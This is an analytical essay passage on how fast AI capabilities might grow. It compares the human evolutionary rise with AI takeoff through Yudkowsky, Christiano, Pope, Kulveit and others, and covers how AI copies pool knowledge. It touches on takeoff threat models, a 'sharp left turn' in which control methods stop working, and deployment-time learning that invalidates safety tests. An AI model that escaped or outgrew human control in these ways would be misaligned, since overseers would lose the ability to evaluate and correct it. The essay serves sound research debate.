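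Deutsch's claim is also hard to test against actual people. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked him whether people who fail at simple tasks could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that if about a quarter of the population fails at something like reading a driving licence, the fault must lie in their mental software, because faulty hardware couldn't be that common. He may be right about the cause, but an adult's theoretical ability to run better software is of little use if nobody knows how to install it.

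Universality also doesn't determine how much its possessors achieve. Deutsch himself thinks that human ancestors could create explanations for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress in that time because their cultures suppressed new ideas. British colonists began settling Tasmania in 1803, and by 1835 violence and disease had killed most Aboriginal Tasmanians and the colonial government had removed nearly all the survivors to a smaller island. Both peoples were universal explainers in Deutsch's sense, but guns, ships and an empire that could send more people were enough for the colonists to take Tasmania.

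Haggstrom (2022) quotes a follower of Deutsch who argues that a machine a thousand times as powerful as a human brain would be roughly as good as a thousand people. The follower means this to be reassuring, but universality at most rules out Bostrom's quality superintelligence. It does not limit how fast such machines could be or how many there could be. An ordinary chess program also beats everyone without being an explainer.

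Deutsch doesn't claim that people could predict what a thinking machine would do. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, an interview with Harris (2016), he calls the growth of knowledge "profoundly unpredictable". In a 2019 essay, he adds that nobody could prove what such a machine would never think without running it. His hope for safety depends on how the machines are raised and treated, rather than on what humans can understand. He expects machines with full rights, raised in an open society, to be no more inclined to violence than other people.

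### Steps that nobody has thought of

Some abilities may exceed language as much as language exceeds a chimpanzee's calls. Nobody can give an example of an ability that humans can't conceive of. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch objects that people also can't know they are universal explainers, because they would never notice an idea they were unable to have. The success of science is only weak evidence that they are, since any problem people have solved must be one that people can solve.

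People can detect an ability they don't have. A colour-blind man can take a red card and a green card that look identical to him, shuffle them behind his back and ask a friend which is which. If the friend is right 50 times in a row, he has excellent evidence that she can see a difference he can't. He can also learn a lot about light and eyes, though perhaps not what red looks like.

One possible sign of such a gap would be a machine that repeatedly produces working designs, or proofs that a simple program can check, which the best specialists can't follow. This alone would not show that the specialists lacked some ability, because the proofs might just be very long. A better test would give people years to study one result, with computers to help and the machine as a tutor. If they came to understand it well enough to solve new problems of the same kind, the gap would be one of speed, memory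 or training, as Deutsch would predict. If they failed, the reason would be less clear, because the machine might have taught badly or the people might have needed more time.

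## What the speed of the human rise implies for the speed of AI progress

The human and chimpanzee lineages split several million years ago, and for most of the time since, neither had much effect on the planet. Then humans went from the first farms to the Moon in about 12,000 years. People who expect AI to become far more capable suddenly often cite this history as a precedent.

How good a precedent the human rise is for AI depends on what caused it. If a few small changes to the brain caused most of it, a few small changes to an AI system might have a similar effect. If people rose because they began to keep and add to one another's knowledge, AI would speed up in the same way only if it still lacked a comparable ability. Writers on AI call the transition from roughly human ability to far greater ability a "takeoff", and they disagree about whether it would take days, years or decades.

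### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much further improvement each improvement to a mind makes possible. He illustrates the question with k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if it is above one. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If a few of the neutrons had not emerged late, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. The speed of an AI takeoff would likewise depend on both how much each round of improvement added and how long it took.

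Nobody can measure k for minds, so Yudkowsky looks for evidence in human evolution. His argument has four steps.

1. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains by blind trial and error.
2. The improvements did not come more and more slowly. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early ancestor that walked upright, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*.
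3. So brains did not become much harder to improve over that range.
4. A machine that redesigned itself would get better at finding improvements as it went along, which natural selection did not. Its progress should therefore accelerate.

Yudkowsky supports the third step with a result from genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s, and in a population of N this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 10,000, a mutation that gives 1 per cent more offspring has a 2 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 1,840 generations. One that gives 0.1 per cent more has a 0.2 per cent chance and takes about 18,400 generations, or about 460,000 years. If later improvements to the brain had brought only tiny benefits, most would never have spread.

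He also points out that the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better wiring had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with less brain, their brains would have shrunk. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, by his figure, so the benefits of extra thinking must have kept outweighing the energy it used.

But these arguments are based on reproductive success, which is not the same as intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if people preferred the cleverest mates, a small gain in intelligence could have led to many more offspring. Culture could have had a similar effect. According to the cultural brain hypothesis, better brains became more valuable as there was more to learn, so brains could have kept growing even if they were getting harder to improve. The evidence also covers intelligence only up to the human level, while the fourth step concerns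 minds beyond it.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that humans gained their power by becoming able to accumulate knowledge, a threshold that nobody can cross twice. He illustrated the objection's force by supposing that a population's achievement depends on how many lifetimes of thought its members can add together.

| Population | Share of each lifetime's thinking that others can build on | Combined thinking, in lifetimes |
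|---|---|---|
| 100 million | None | 1, since everyone starts afresh |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 1,000 | All | 1,000 |
| 100 million | All | 100 million |

In a population of 100 million, sharing the first 1 per cent of their thinking multiplies achievement by a million, and sharing the other 99 per cent multiplies it by only a hundred. A thousand people who share 1 per cent outdo 100 million who share none, but a thousand machines that share everything don't outdo 100 million people who share 1 per cent.

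Yudkowsky replies that such a young species is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already. He also asks why the printing press and the industrial revolution had such large effects if speech and writing had already brought most of the gain. A hundredfold increase would still be enormous, so the example helps his opponents less than it first appears to. Its numbers are also invented, and nobody knows what share of human thinking other people can build on.

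### What evolution was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) quotes at length. He argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection barely favored it. An animal that passes on knowledge mostly helps others, so its own offspring gain little. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Once selection began to favor such changes, technological ability could rise sharply even though reproductive success was rising smoothly.

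AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful. Christiano expects them to adopt simple improvements as they become available, so usefulness should grow without a sudden jump. He still expects fast growth, and predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

Ngo suggests that culture may have been of little use to animals until they could copy well, and doubts that evolution just overlooked it. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, a chain of learners lasts for ten people on average. At 95 per cent it lasts for 20. Small gains in accuracy could therefore suddenly make culture worth having. One reader objected that some skills are harder to copy than others. Learners might copy fishing well enough to pass it on long before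 they could do the same with house-building, so the total number of skills could still grow smoothly.

Ngo also doubts that developers will always work on the right ideas. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*. If computing power keeps growing while everyone misses a good idea, it may produce a bigger jump when someone finds it. Developers may also train systems on whatever is easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow, as they did when they trained the language model GPT-3 to predict text. He put the probability that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful change at about 30 per cent, though he called his estimates very rough.

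In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defended Christiano with a hypothetical example. After years of studying physics, a student may learn abstract algebra very quickly when general relativity requires it. The student's ability at algebra jumps, but only because they had been trying to learn something else. Shah argued that what people select for matters, not how cleverly they select, so even clumsy developers would make continuous progress in usefulness if they kept selecting for it.

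This answers the GPT-3 example well, because developers test a finished system on many tasks besides the one they trained it on. A mismatch between what a system is trained to do and what makes it useful is unlikely to last for millions of years. But an ability that nobody tests for could improve a great deal before anyone noticed.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the fact that evolution has no aim. Natural selection favoured brains that could chip flint and outwit rivals, and the same kind of brain could also build nuclear reactors. He concluded that there must be designs in which a small change brings ability in many fields at once, and that AI developers might come across one too. He accused Christiano of assuming smooth progress by default and then dismissing the best-known exception.

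Yudkowsky is right that pointing out that evolution was different doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. But his inference holds only if a small change in the brain opened those fields by itself. If the change merely allowed knowledge to accumulate, people may have needed centuries of work to open each one.

A 2019 essay questioned Christiano's premise that evolution was hardly selecting for culture. It drew on a model by Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues in which individuals could learn alone or from others, and larger brains took more resources to maintain. Brains and social learning reinforced each other when copying was accurate, some individuals made their own discoveries, the environment rewarded extra knowledge, and the most successful individuals did not have far more offspring than the rest. Under these conditions, natural selection favoured cultural learning, and a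 takeoff still occurred. The essay concluded that AI might improve very quickly once developers found the right combination of learning alone and learning from others.

Shah said that this moved him slightly towards expecting discontinuities, but he argued that the model's reasons for social learning apply poorly to machines. Human brains need disproportionately more resources as they grow, and people die. Suppose the resources a brain needs rise with the square of what it has to discover. One brain that makes 1,000 discoveries needs 1,000,000 units, while 1,000 brains that make one discovery each need 1,000 units in total, plus whatever sharing requires. If a machine's needs instead rise in direct proportion, both arrangements take 1,000 units before any sharing, and putting everything in one machine is simpler. Shah still expected AI to learn from people, because that gives it access to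 what they already know.

### Pope's one-time release

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) tries to explain the speed of the human rise without any sudden improvement in the brain. He is arguing against the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when AI rapidly becomes much more capable in many fields and existing methods of controlling it stop working. Pope first distinguishes two kinds of learning. Genetic evolution is slow but carries over from one generation to the next, whereas an animal learns quickly within its lifetime but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies.

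To compare their speeds, Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Evolution makes one update per generation. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, that still amounts to about 126,000 updates. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. On this account, brains had been learning very quickly all along, and culture only preserved more of what they learned.

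The calculation treats one brain update as worth at least as much as one generation of selection across a whole species. Pope thinks this is conservative, because brains probably learn more efficiently than evolution. But selection acts on many genes at once, and much of what a brain learns is trivial or specific to one person, such as where someone left the axe. Most of the rest is knowledge the group already has, as when a child learns to make a fire.

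The fraction of one in 10,000 is also a guess, but it could be a thousand times too high and culture would still be much faster than genetic evolution. At one in ten million, culture would be about 126 times as fast, and at one in a billion it would be barely faster. Boyd and colleagues cite a comparison of archaeological finds with fossils in which artefacts changed about fifty times faster per generation than bones. This doesn't refute Pope, because the sizes of pots and teeth are not amounts of knowledge, but it shows how much the answer depends on what one counts.

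Pope then argues that AI training contains no comparable waste. Developers spend most of their computing power on a single large training run, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and making one small change to the design. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of that work would bring only a modest gain. At a fourfold increase per model, the figure would be 33 per cent.

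He still thinks a fast takeoff could happen in two ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress could accelerate around the time they contribute more than people do. (Developers have since begun to measure these contributions.) AI systems could also seek out training data that would give them new abilities, for instance by running and analysing biological experiments much faster than human scientists.

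Pope expects neither route to cause as large a jump as culture did, and he thinks researchers could study both in advance by experimenting on existing systems. He considers the second route riskier, because a model's values depend more on its training data than on details of its design. But he expects that route to have limits, since a system can't learn much about a new field without collecting new data from it.

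### Kulveit's reply and the missing cause

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, awarded Pope's essay first prize in a 2023 contest, which prompted several replies. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that animals were already passing on information outside their genes, through teaching, imitation, chemical signals and structures such as beaver dams. Kulveit also cited mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. They make up about a tenth of the neurons in some parts of the monkey cortex. If animals had such channels for millions of years, it is odd that so much useful knowledge was still being lost.

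Pope answered that these channels were full, and that they gave each generation a fixed head start that didn't grow. The animal evidence mostly fits this. Chimpanzees learned to use the ball machine from one another, but the solution they passed on stayed the same. Kulveit replied that mirror neurons could probably carry much more than animals pass on, so something other than capacity must have held them back. Mirror neurons are weak evidence for this, because monkeys that have them imitate little. But the argument doesn't depend on mirror neurons, since an animal might have a good channel and nothing worth sending through it.

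Kulveit proposes instead that the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution. Practices and ideas spread from brain to brain, and at some point each began to produce more than one lasting copy on average. This started a second evolutionary process in human brains, much faster than the genetic one. Through it, humans arrived at fire, symbolic language and the division of labour, each of which made further discoveries easier. The process could have started abruptly even if brains and the channels of communication between them had changed very little.

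He illustrates this with a fantasy world in which anyone who exactly repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell that brings 50 per cent more offspring. A species with plenty of memory and good imitation could still go a million years without the spell, until someone stumbled on it and everything changed. Symbolic language might have been a similar discovery, a better way of using channels that already existed. If so, measuring how well AI systems can store and transmit knowledge wouldn't reveal whether they were about to make such a discovery.

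Pope said he was not mainly trying to explain why humans, in particular, crossed the threshold. He can explain why progress was so fast afterwards without answering that question, but his forecast needs an answer, because whether AI still has a similar threshold ahead depends on what the human one was. Kulveit also doubted that AI had no waste left to eliminate. In 2023, if someone explained a new idea to GPT-4, the model retained none of it in a new conversation. This resembles the loss of learning at death that Pope considers unique to animals.

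Kulveit thinks we don't understand the origin of culture well enough to use it as evidence for a sudden AI takeoff, or to dismiss it as evidence.

### How much one precedent can show

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected to Pope's standard of evidence. If civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, with slow and steady gains throughout, we would surely take that as some reason to expect slow and steady gains from AI. Its quick development must therefore be some reason to expect the opposite.

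Pope replied that what matters is how probable the human jump was on each hypothesis. Bayes' rule expresses this as:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the human jump if minds tend to improve in jumps) / (chance of it if they don't)

Suppose we start with even odds that minds have a general tendency of this kind, and the top figure is 1. If wasted learning made the human jump inevitable with or without such a tendency, the bottom figure is also 1, so the jump is no evidence and the odds stay even. This is Pope's position. If the bottom figure is 0.9, the probability of a general tendency rises from 50 to 53 per cent. At 0.5 it rises to 67 per cent, and at 0.1 to 91 per cent.

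Christiano had similarly argued that the more plausible his own explanation was before anyone looked at the human case, the less we can learn from that case about intelligence in general.

So Mowshowitz is right that "no evidence" is too strong unless Pope's explanation is certain, and Kulveit gives good reasons to think it isn't. But if the explanation is probably right, the human precedent should change our expectations only a little, and it is also just one case.

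Mowshowitz thinks that the two routes Pope allows closely resemble culture, because people learned to teach one another and created material to learn from, and AI systems would be doing the same. If AI systems could do research as well as people, only faster and in many copies, he sees no reason why progress shouldn't become many times faster. Pope agrees that such a takeoff could be fast, but he thinks we should predict it from what we know about AI, since the history of human evolution adds almost nothing.

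### What the archaeological dates add

All these arguments assume the human rise was sudden. Archaeologists can partly check this, because stone tools survive and they can estimate brain size from fossil skulls.

*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses a statistical model to estimate that people first made Oldowan tools (simple flakes and the stones they came from) between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Including an older-looking group of tools from Lomekwi in Kenya moves the estimated origin of flaked tools back to about 3.9 million years ago. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap between African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that people had lost the skill.

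If early toolmakers learned to make simple stone flakes from one another throughout, the tradition lasted for an immense time with little improvement. That would support Kulveit's claim that the ability to pass things on was not what had been missing. However, the archaeological record would look much the same if people had kept reinventing the flakes.

Signs of accumulation come much later. The archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years. They compared these tools with ones made by other primates and in experiments, to estimate how complex tools could get without cumulative culture. The ancient tools clearly exceeded that level only after about 600,000 years ago.

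Other researchers give compatible dates. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began fixing stone points to wooden shafts and making stone tools that are very hard to learn to make by watching others. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a study of the Jaljulia site in Israel, also interprets some late handaxes as products of cumulative culture. But wood, skins and string rarely survive, so cumulative culture could have begun earlier in other crafts.

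By 600,000 years ago, human ancestors already had brains much larger than a chimpanzee's, so most of the growth in brain size came before clear evidence of accumulation in stone tools. Most of the growth in technology came long afterwards. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, farming began about 12,000 years ago, and industry began only in the last few centuries. This timeline is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small change in the brain quickly brought technological power.

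The brain could still have changed later without leaving a trace on the skull. *The Acheulean handaxe* discusses such an "upgrade" as an explanation for why tools changed much faster after handaxes disappeared, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. If the upgrade came about 100,000 years ago, it could explain why signs of modern behaviour, such as ornaments, appear at several African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago. But these signs then vanish and return at different times in different places. People wouldn't have lost and regained an inherited ability, but they could easily have lost a custom when a group shrank or broke up.

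The long delay is also a problem for Pope's figure of 100,000. At that rate, culture would have added as much in its first thousand years as genetic evolution adds in 100 million, and nothing in the record resembles this. Early people must have passed on far less new knowledge than one part in 10,000 of what they learned, and the share must have grown later. For most of its history, then, culture only gradually saved learning that would otherwise have been lost, even if the change was quick compared with genetic evolution.

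One of Pope's readers asked why farming societies then pulled so far ahead of earlier ones. This may have happened without a second jump. The imaginary population that added 10 units plus 11 per cent of its stock in each generation followed the same rules throughout, but its growth would look like an explosion to anyone who saw only the last few generations. Farming probably also sped up accumulation in real populations, because it fed more people, who could invent more and feed more people still.

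The dates suggest that a process can cross a threshold long before its effects become obvious, but they are little help in estimating how long the delay would be for machines. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 12,000 generations of 25 years each. If AI systems needed as many rounds of learning from one another, the process would take 6,000 years at one round every six months, about 33 years at one a day, and a little over eight days at one a minute.

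## The argument that machines would accumulate knowledge faster than people

Every child starts out knowing almost nothing, but what an AI system learns is stored in a file that its owner can copy and run elsewhere. Some writers therefore expect AI to gain even more power from shared knowledge than people have.

Levy admits that machines might accumulate knowledge faster than people, and Grace thinks it likely, but Dwarkesh Patel makes this the main argument of *What fully automated firms will look like*. Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, starts from Henrich's idea of the collective brain, but notes that people teach slowly because nobody can copy and paste from one brain to another. He imagines a company with a million copies of its best engineers and a central AI that absorbs whatever each copy learns. He assumes the machines can already do almost anything a person can, and he is only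 25 per cent sure that such companies would work roughly like this.

### Reading everything and keeping it

Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 80,000 years to read that much. People learn far more from each word, since a child of twelve speaks fluently after hearing perhaps 100 million. But the model's training text covers many more subjects. No one in the BaYaka population knew all 32 of its medicinal plants, whereas one language model can hold a fair amount of information about botany, tax law and plumbing. This breadth could matter for invention, which mostly combines existing things.

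Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks machines also store knowledge better. In an interview that Digital Scholarship quotes, he says that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots hold far more knowledge. This is true of the facts a quiz could cover, but much of the brain deals with seeing, moving and recognising particular people and places, which a quiz doesn't test.

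Copying a trained system exactly also avoids the losses that threaten human skills. Without this copying loss, the α in Henrich's model of toolmaking, a single machine could preserve a skill forever. But exact copies also have no variation, β, and in the model all improvement comes from variation. To improve the skill, the copies would have to learn different things and then share them.

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, explains why digital models can be copied and brains can't. Digital computers need precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but they can run exactly the same model on different hardware. Hinton calls these models immortal because their knowledge can outlast any particular machine. An analogue device could use much less energy by exploiting the quirks of its own parts, as he thinks brains do, but what it learned would work only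 in those parts and would be lost when they failed. A younger device could learn from it only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton calls a "slow and painful" kind of education.

The simple model of knowledge growth shows how much immortality might help machines. The population that kept 90 per cent of its knowledge levelled off at 100 units, but if it had lost nothing, its knowledge would have kept growing by the same 10 units a generation without limit. The comparison slightly overstates the machines' advantage, because books also outlive the people who write them, and death mainly destroys what nobody recorded. A stored model is also useful only if somebody runs it or passes on what it learned to a later one.

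### How identical copies pool what they learn

A neural network holds what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. During training, a program gives the network some data, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the errors, and makes those changes. Suppose 1,000 copies start with the same weights, w, and each studies different data. Each copy calculates its own changes, Δ, and then every copy adopts the average:

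new w = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀₀₀) / 1,000

Copies of a neural network can pool what they learn by averaging the changes each would make to its weights. If one of two copies would raise a certain weight by 0.04 and the other would lower it by 0.02, both raise it by 0.01. In the simplest training method, each change is proportional to the slope of the error, and the average of the slopes is the slope of the average error. So if the copies studied equal amounts of data, they all take exactly the step that one network would have taken after studying all of it. With a thousand copies, each benefits from all the data after studying only a thousandth of it. Developers train large models in much this way, with thousands of chips working on different data at once.

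Hinton had long believed that AI would become smarter by working more like the brain. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he says he changed his mind when he realised that digital systems, unlike brains, could share in this way. He thinks this sharing explains why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The copies learn only what one network could have learned by studying all the data itself, but they learn it sooner, which can matter a great deal when one network would take a thousand times as long.

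Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't work if their designs differ, because the weights don't correspond. It can fail even when the designs are the same. For example, a tiny network can calculate x − y with two units. The first passes on x, with an output weight of 1, and the second passes on y, with an output weight of −1. Another network does the same calculation with the two units swapped. In the average of the two networks, each unit passes on (x + y)/2 and has an output weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the output is 0 whatever x and y are.

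Networks that began training from different random weights are likely to have this problem on a huge scale. Hinton's copies avoid it because they start identical and share their weight changes before their weights diverge much. Systems built by different companies have to learn from one another's outputs, as people do, though they can process far more examples in a day than a person.

Even identical copies can't share everything well by averaging. If all 1,000 have slightly different evidence of the same pattern, the average will probably be better than any one copy's estimate. But if one copy makes a discovery, averaging shrinks its weight changes to a thousandth of their size. That copy would do better to write the discovery down for the others to study. Patel expects his central AI to use written summaries, and to insert particular insights by editing weights directly. Direct editing may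 now be less speculative, since Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can usefully edit the weights of language models.

### Comparing speech with weights

Speech is very slow by comparison. Coupé, Oh and colleagues found that human languages all convey about 39 bits a second (*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, 2019). The bits measure how hard it is to guess the next syllable. As CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains, a syllable carries one bit if there are two possibilities and two bits if there are four. The 17 languages in the study ranged from 5 to 8 bits a syllable, so speakers need about eight syllables a second in the least dense language and five in the densest.

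A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number, takes up 8 trillion bits. Reading it aloud at the speed of speech would take

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 205 billion seconds ≈ 6,500 years

A data-centre cable that carries 100 billion bits a second could send a one-terabyte file in 80 seconds. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they pool what they have learned. A person would need about 800 years to say that much.

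These figures exaggerate the advantage because they count the bits in a model's weights rather than the knowledge stored in them. An untrained network of the same size, with random weights, takes just as long to read aloud but contains no knowledge. Storing each weight as a 4-bit number would halve the reading time, often with little effect on what the model can do.

People also don't need to say most of what they mean, because they share a language, similar bodies and a great deal of experience. A few words can therefore greatly change what a listener does. The advice that Burke and Wills's party needed about nardoo was "Roast it first", which is three syllables, or about 20 bits. Copies of a model share even more context and can also send each other short messages.

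Machines probably still have a large advantage. Even if only one bit in a thousand of the file were useful knowledge, and every bit of speech were useful, a person would need six and a half years to say it all. But Patel suggests in a footnote that even machines might benefit from communicating in a limited set of symbols, because having to compress a thought can turn it into an insight.

### Bostrom's collective superintelligence

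Many such copies working together might become what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. *Collective superintelligence* gives his definition as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. No member has to be cleverer than a person. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks such a system would be best at tasks it could divide into parts, and that it would improve with more members or better organisation. He also thinks it could eventually develop the faster or qualitatively better minds he describes elsewhere. Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adds that copies might cooperate perfectly, which no human organisation does.

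But more minds may not bring proportionately more discoveries. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimated that significant scientific advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The reader blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't keep up with most of what others publish. Others thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A researcher on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments were fairly simple and that each one since had been much harder.

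Machines that read everything and pooled what they learned could largely overcome the difficulty of keeping up with existing knowledge. Like people, they would find discoveries getting harder, although they could put more and faster workers on them. The reader's estimate is consistent with both explanations, and it depends on which advances historians consider significant.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

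In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Scientists had published descriptions of it, but Collins found no one who had built a working laser from written sources alone. The successful builders had been in contact with people who already had one. A machine that had read every paper on the subject might have done no better than the laboratories that failed.

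Much of the knowledge people inherit is left out of written texts, so reading more won't supply it. Apprentices learn it by handling the material while someone corrects them. Grace replies that AI systems could also learn from people and artefacts if society gave them the same opportunities. They would need cameras, robots and people willing to let them into workshops.

Unwritten skills could give machines an advantage over people once one machine had learned them. A master glassblower can't put everything she knows into words, so each apprentice has to spend years learning it. Copying a machine's weights would copy its skills, which is why Patel's million engineers keep all their tacit knowledge. Manual skills may be harder to copy, since a robot that has learned to blow glass with one kind of hand might have to practise again with another.

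### Slow experiments and shared mistakes

Learning something new about the world often requires waiting for results. A thousand copies of a machine can run a thousand experiments at once if they have the laboratories, but ten one-year experiments take ten years if each depends on the result of the last. Suppose a project takes people ten years, eight spent thinking and two waiting for results. Machines that did all the thinking instantly would finish it in two years, five times as fast, and greater intelligence could then speed it up only by reducing the waiting.

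Better thinking can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments, because a researcher who chooses them well needs fewer. Laboratories also repeat one another's failed experiments because failures are seldom published, whereas connected copies of an AI system could all learn of a failure the same day.

Copies may also all make the same mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But 101 copies that have learned the same falsehood will all give the same wrong answer and seem to confirm one another. Nearly identical plants have a similar weakness. In the 1840s many poor Irish families depended on a single variety of potato, and one disease destroyed most of the crop.

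Developers could add variety by building systems that differ. *Superintelligence 5* notes that one fast mind could also provide variety without a group, by trying several approaches in turn. But systems with different weights can't simply average them, so a population would have to give up some of its fastest sharing to get more variety. Henrich and Muthukrishna's account of human invention contains the same trade-off, since a society that copies the best current design too quickly stops developing alternatives. Patel relies on Henrich for the benefits of sharing, but his picture of perfect sharing throughout a company hardly allows for this drawback.

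### Learning after training

Hinton's thousands of copies pool what they learn during training, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after its developer releases it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a chatbot that seems to remember a user is consulting notes in a separate database. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most generative AI systems in use don't update their weights as they work. Hindustan Times' *Next AI advantage will be continuous improvement* gives the example of an AI customer-service agent that applies the wrong refund policy. A human colleague corrects it, but weeks later it repeats the mistake with another customer.

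Copies working for different customers are therefore much like the copied minds that earlier writers imagined, according to Sotala and Valpola (2012). Those minds shared every memory from before the copying but had no special way to share what they learned afterwards.

Part of the difficulty is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses older skills as it learns new ones. Different skills share many of the same weights, so training on something new changes weights that older skills depend on, and nothing in the new data corrects the damage. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that the problem gets worse as language models get larger. Researchers can reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones, or by training only a small set of added weights. *CLaaS* proposes a way for models to learn from feedback on their work, partly by replaying earlier experiences.

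Experts disagree about how close a solution is. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for businesses, reviewed the leading ideas in February and concluded that none avoids the trade-off between learning new things and damaging a model's existing abilities. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that existing techniques might be enough if they work at a larger scale. In October 2026 researchers were still publishing remedies for forgetting, including *HyperRepair* (2026), which tries to recover general abilities that models lose when developers train them further for a particular purpose.

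Developers work around the problem by collecting feedback and training a new version. Machine knowledge therefore ratchets up with each release, which is slow compared with Hinton's averaging but fast compared with a human generation. Between releases, copies can read one another's notes, so a lesson that one writes down can reach the others within seconds. But they have to apply it from a written description, as a person would from a manual, and skills that are hard to put into words are hard to pass on this way.

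Even if researchers solve forgetting, developers may want to keep the weights of released models fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a safety test remains valid only until the model changes. If a million copies kept learning from their users and pooling the results, the model in use could soon differ from any version that anyone had tested.

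## What AI systems have done with human knowledge so far

A language model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If AI systems only pass on the knowledge in that text, they will depend on people for anything new. If they also make discoveries and build on them, they could eventually accumulate knowledge of their own.

### Libraries or participants

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, let people use information that others have gathered, and that people who treat the models as intelligent agents misunderstand them. The price of wheat compresses what thousands of farmers and bakers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A large model similarly compresses an enormous amount of text, and can then rearrange it on request. On this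 view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

The model would then be more like the library where Thwaites found his woodcut than like Thwaites himself, who had a goal and tried something else when his first furnace failed. Farrell and colleagues think that people and other animals can act in this way because they perceive a changing world, build models of it and revise them as evidence comes in. Cultural technologies depend on these abilities, since copying would be pointless if nobody discovered anything. A machine might one day have them too, but in March 2025 Farrell and colleagues thought existing systems were very far from having them and that making large models larger wouldn't help. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on their article, likewise treats it as a "category error" to see large models as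 early versions of self-motivated agents.

AI could still matter a great deal. Farrell and colleagues point out that cheaper printing played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution.

Culture changes because people produce new variants, pass them on and select among them. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue that machines now do all three. Chatbots pass knowledge on. Recommender systems select by influencing which songs, articles and people anyone comes across. The Go program AlphaGo produced something new in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, when it played a move that it estimated a human would make one time in 10,000.

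Professional Go players hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, as measured by a later program's rating of their moves. They improved suddenly after AlphaGo's victory. They copied some of its moves and built on them, playing moves that neither AlphaGo nor earlier players had used.

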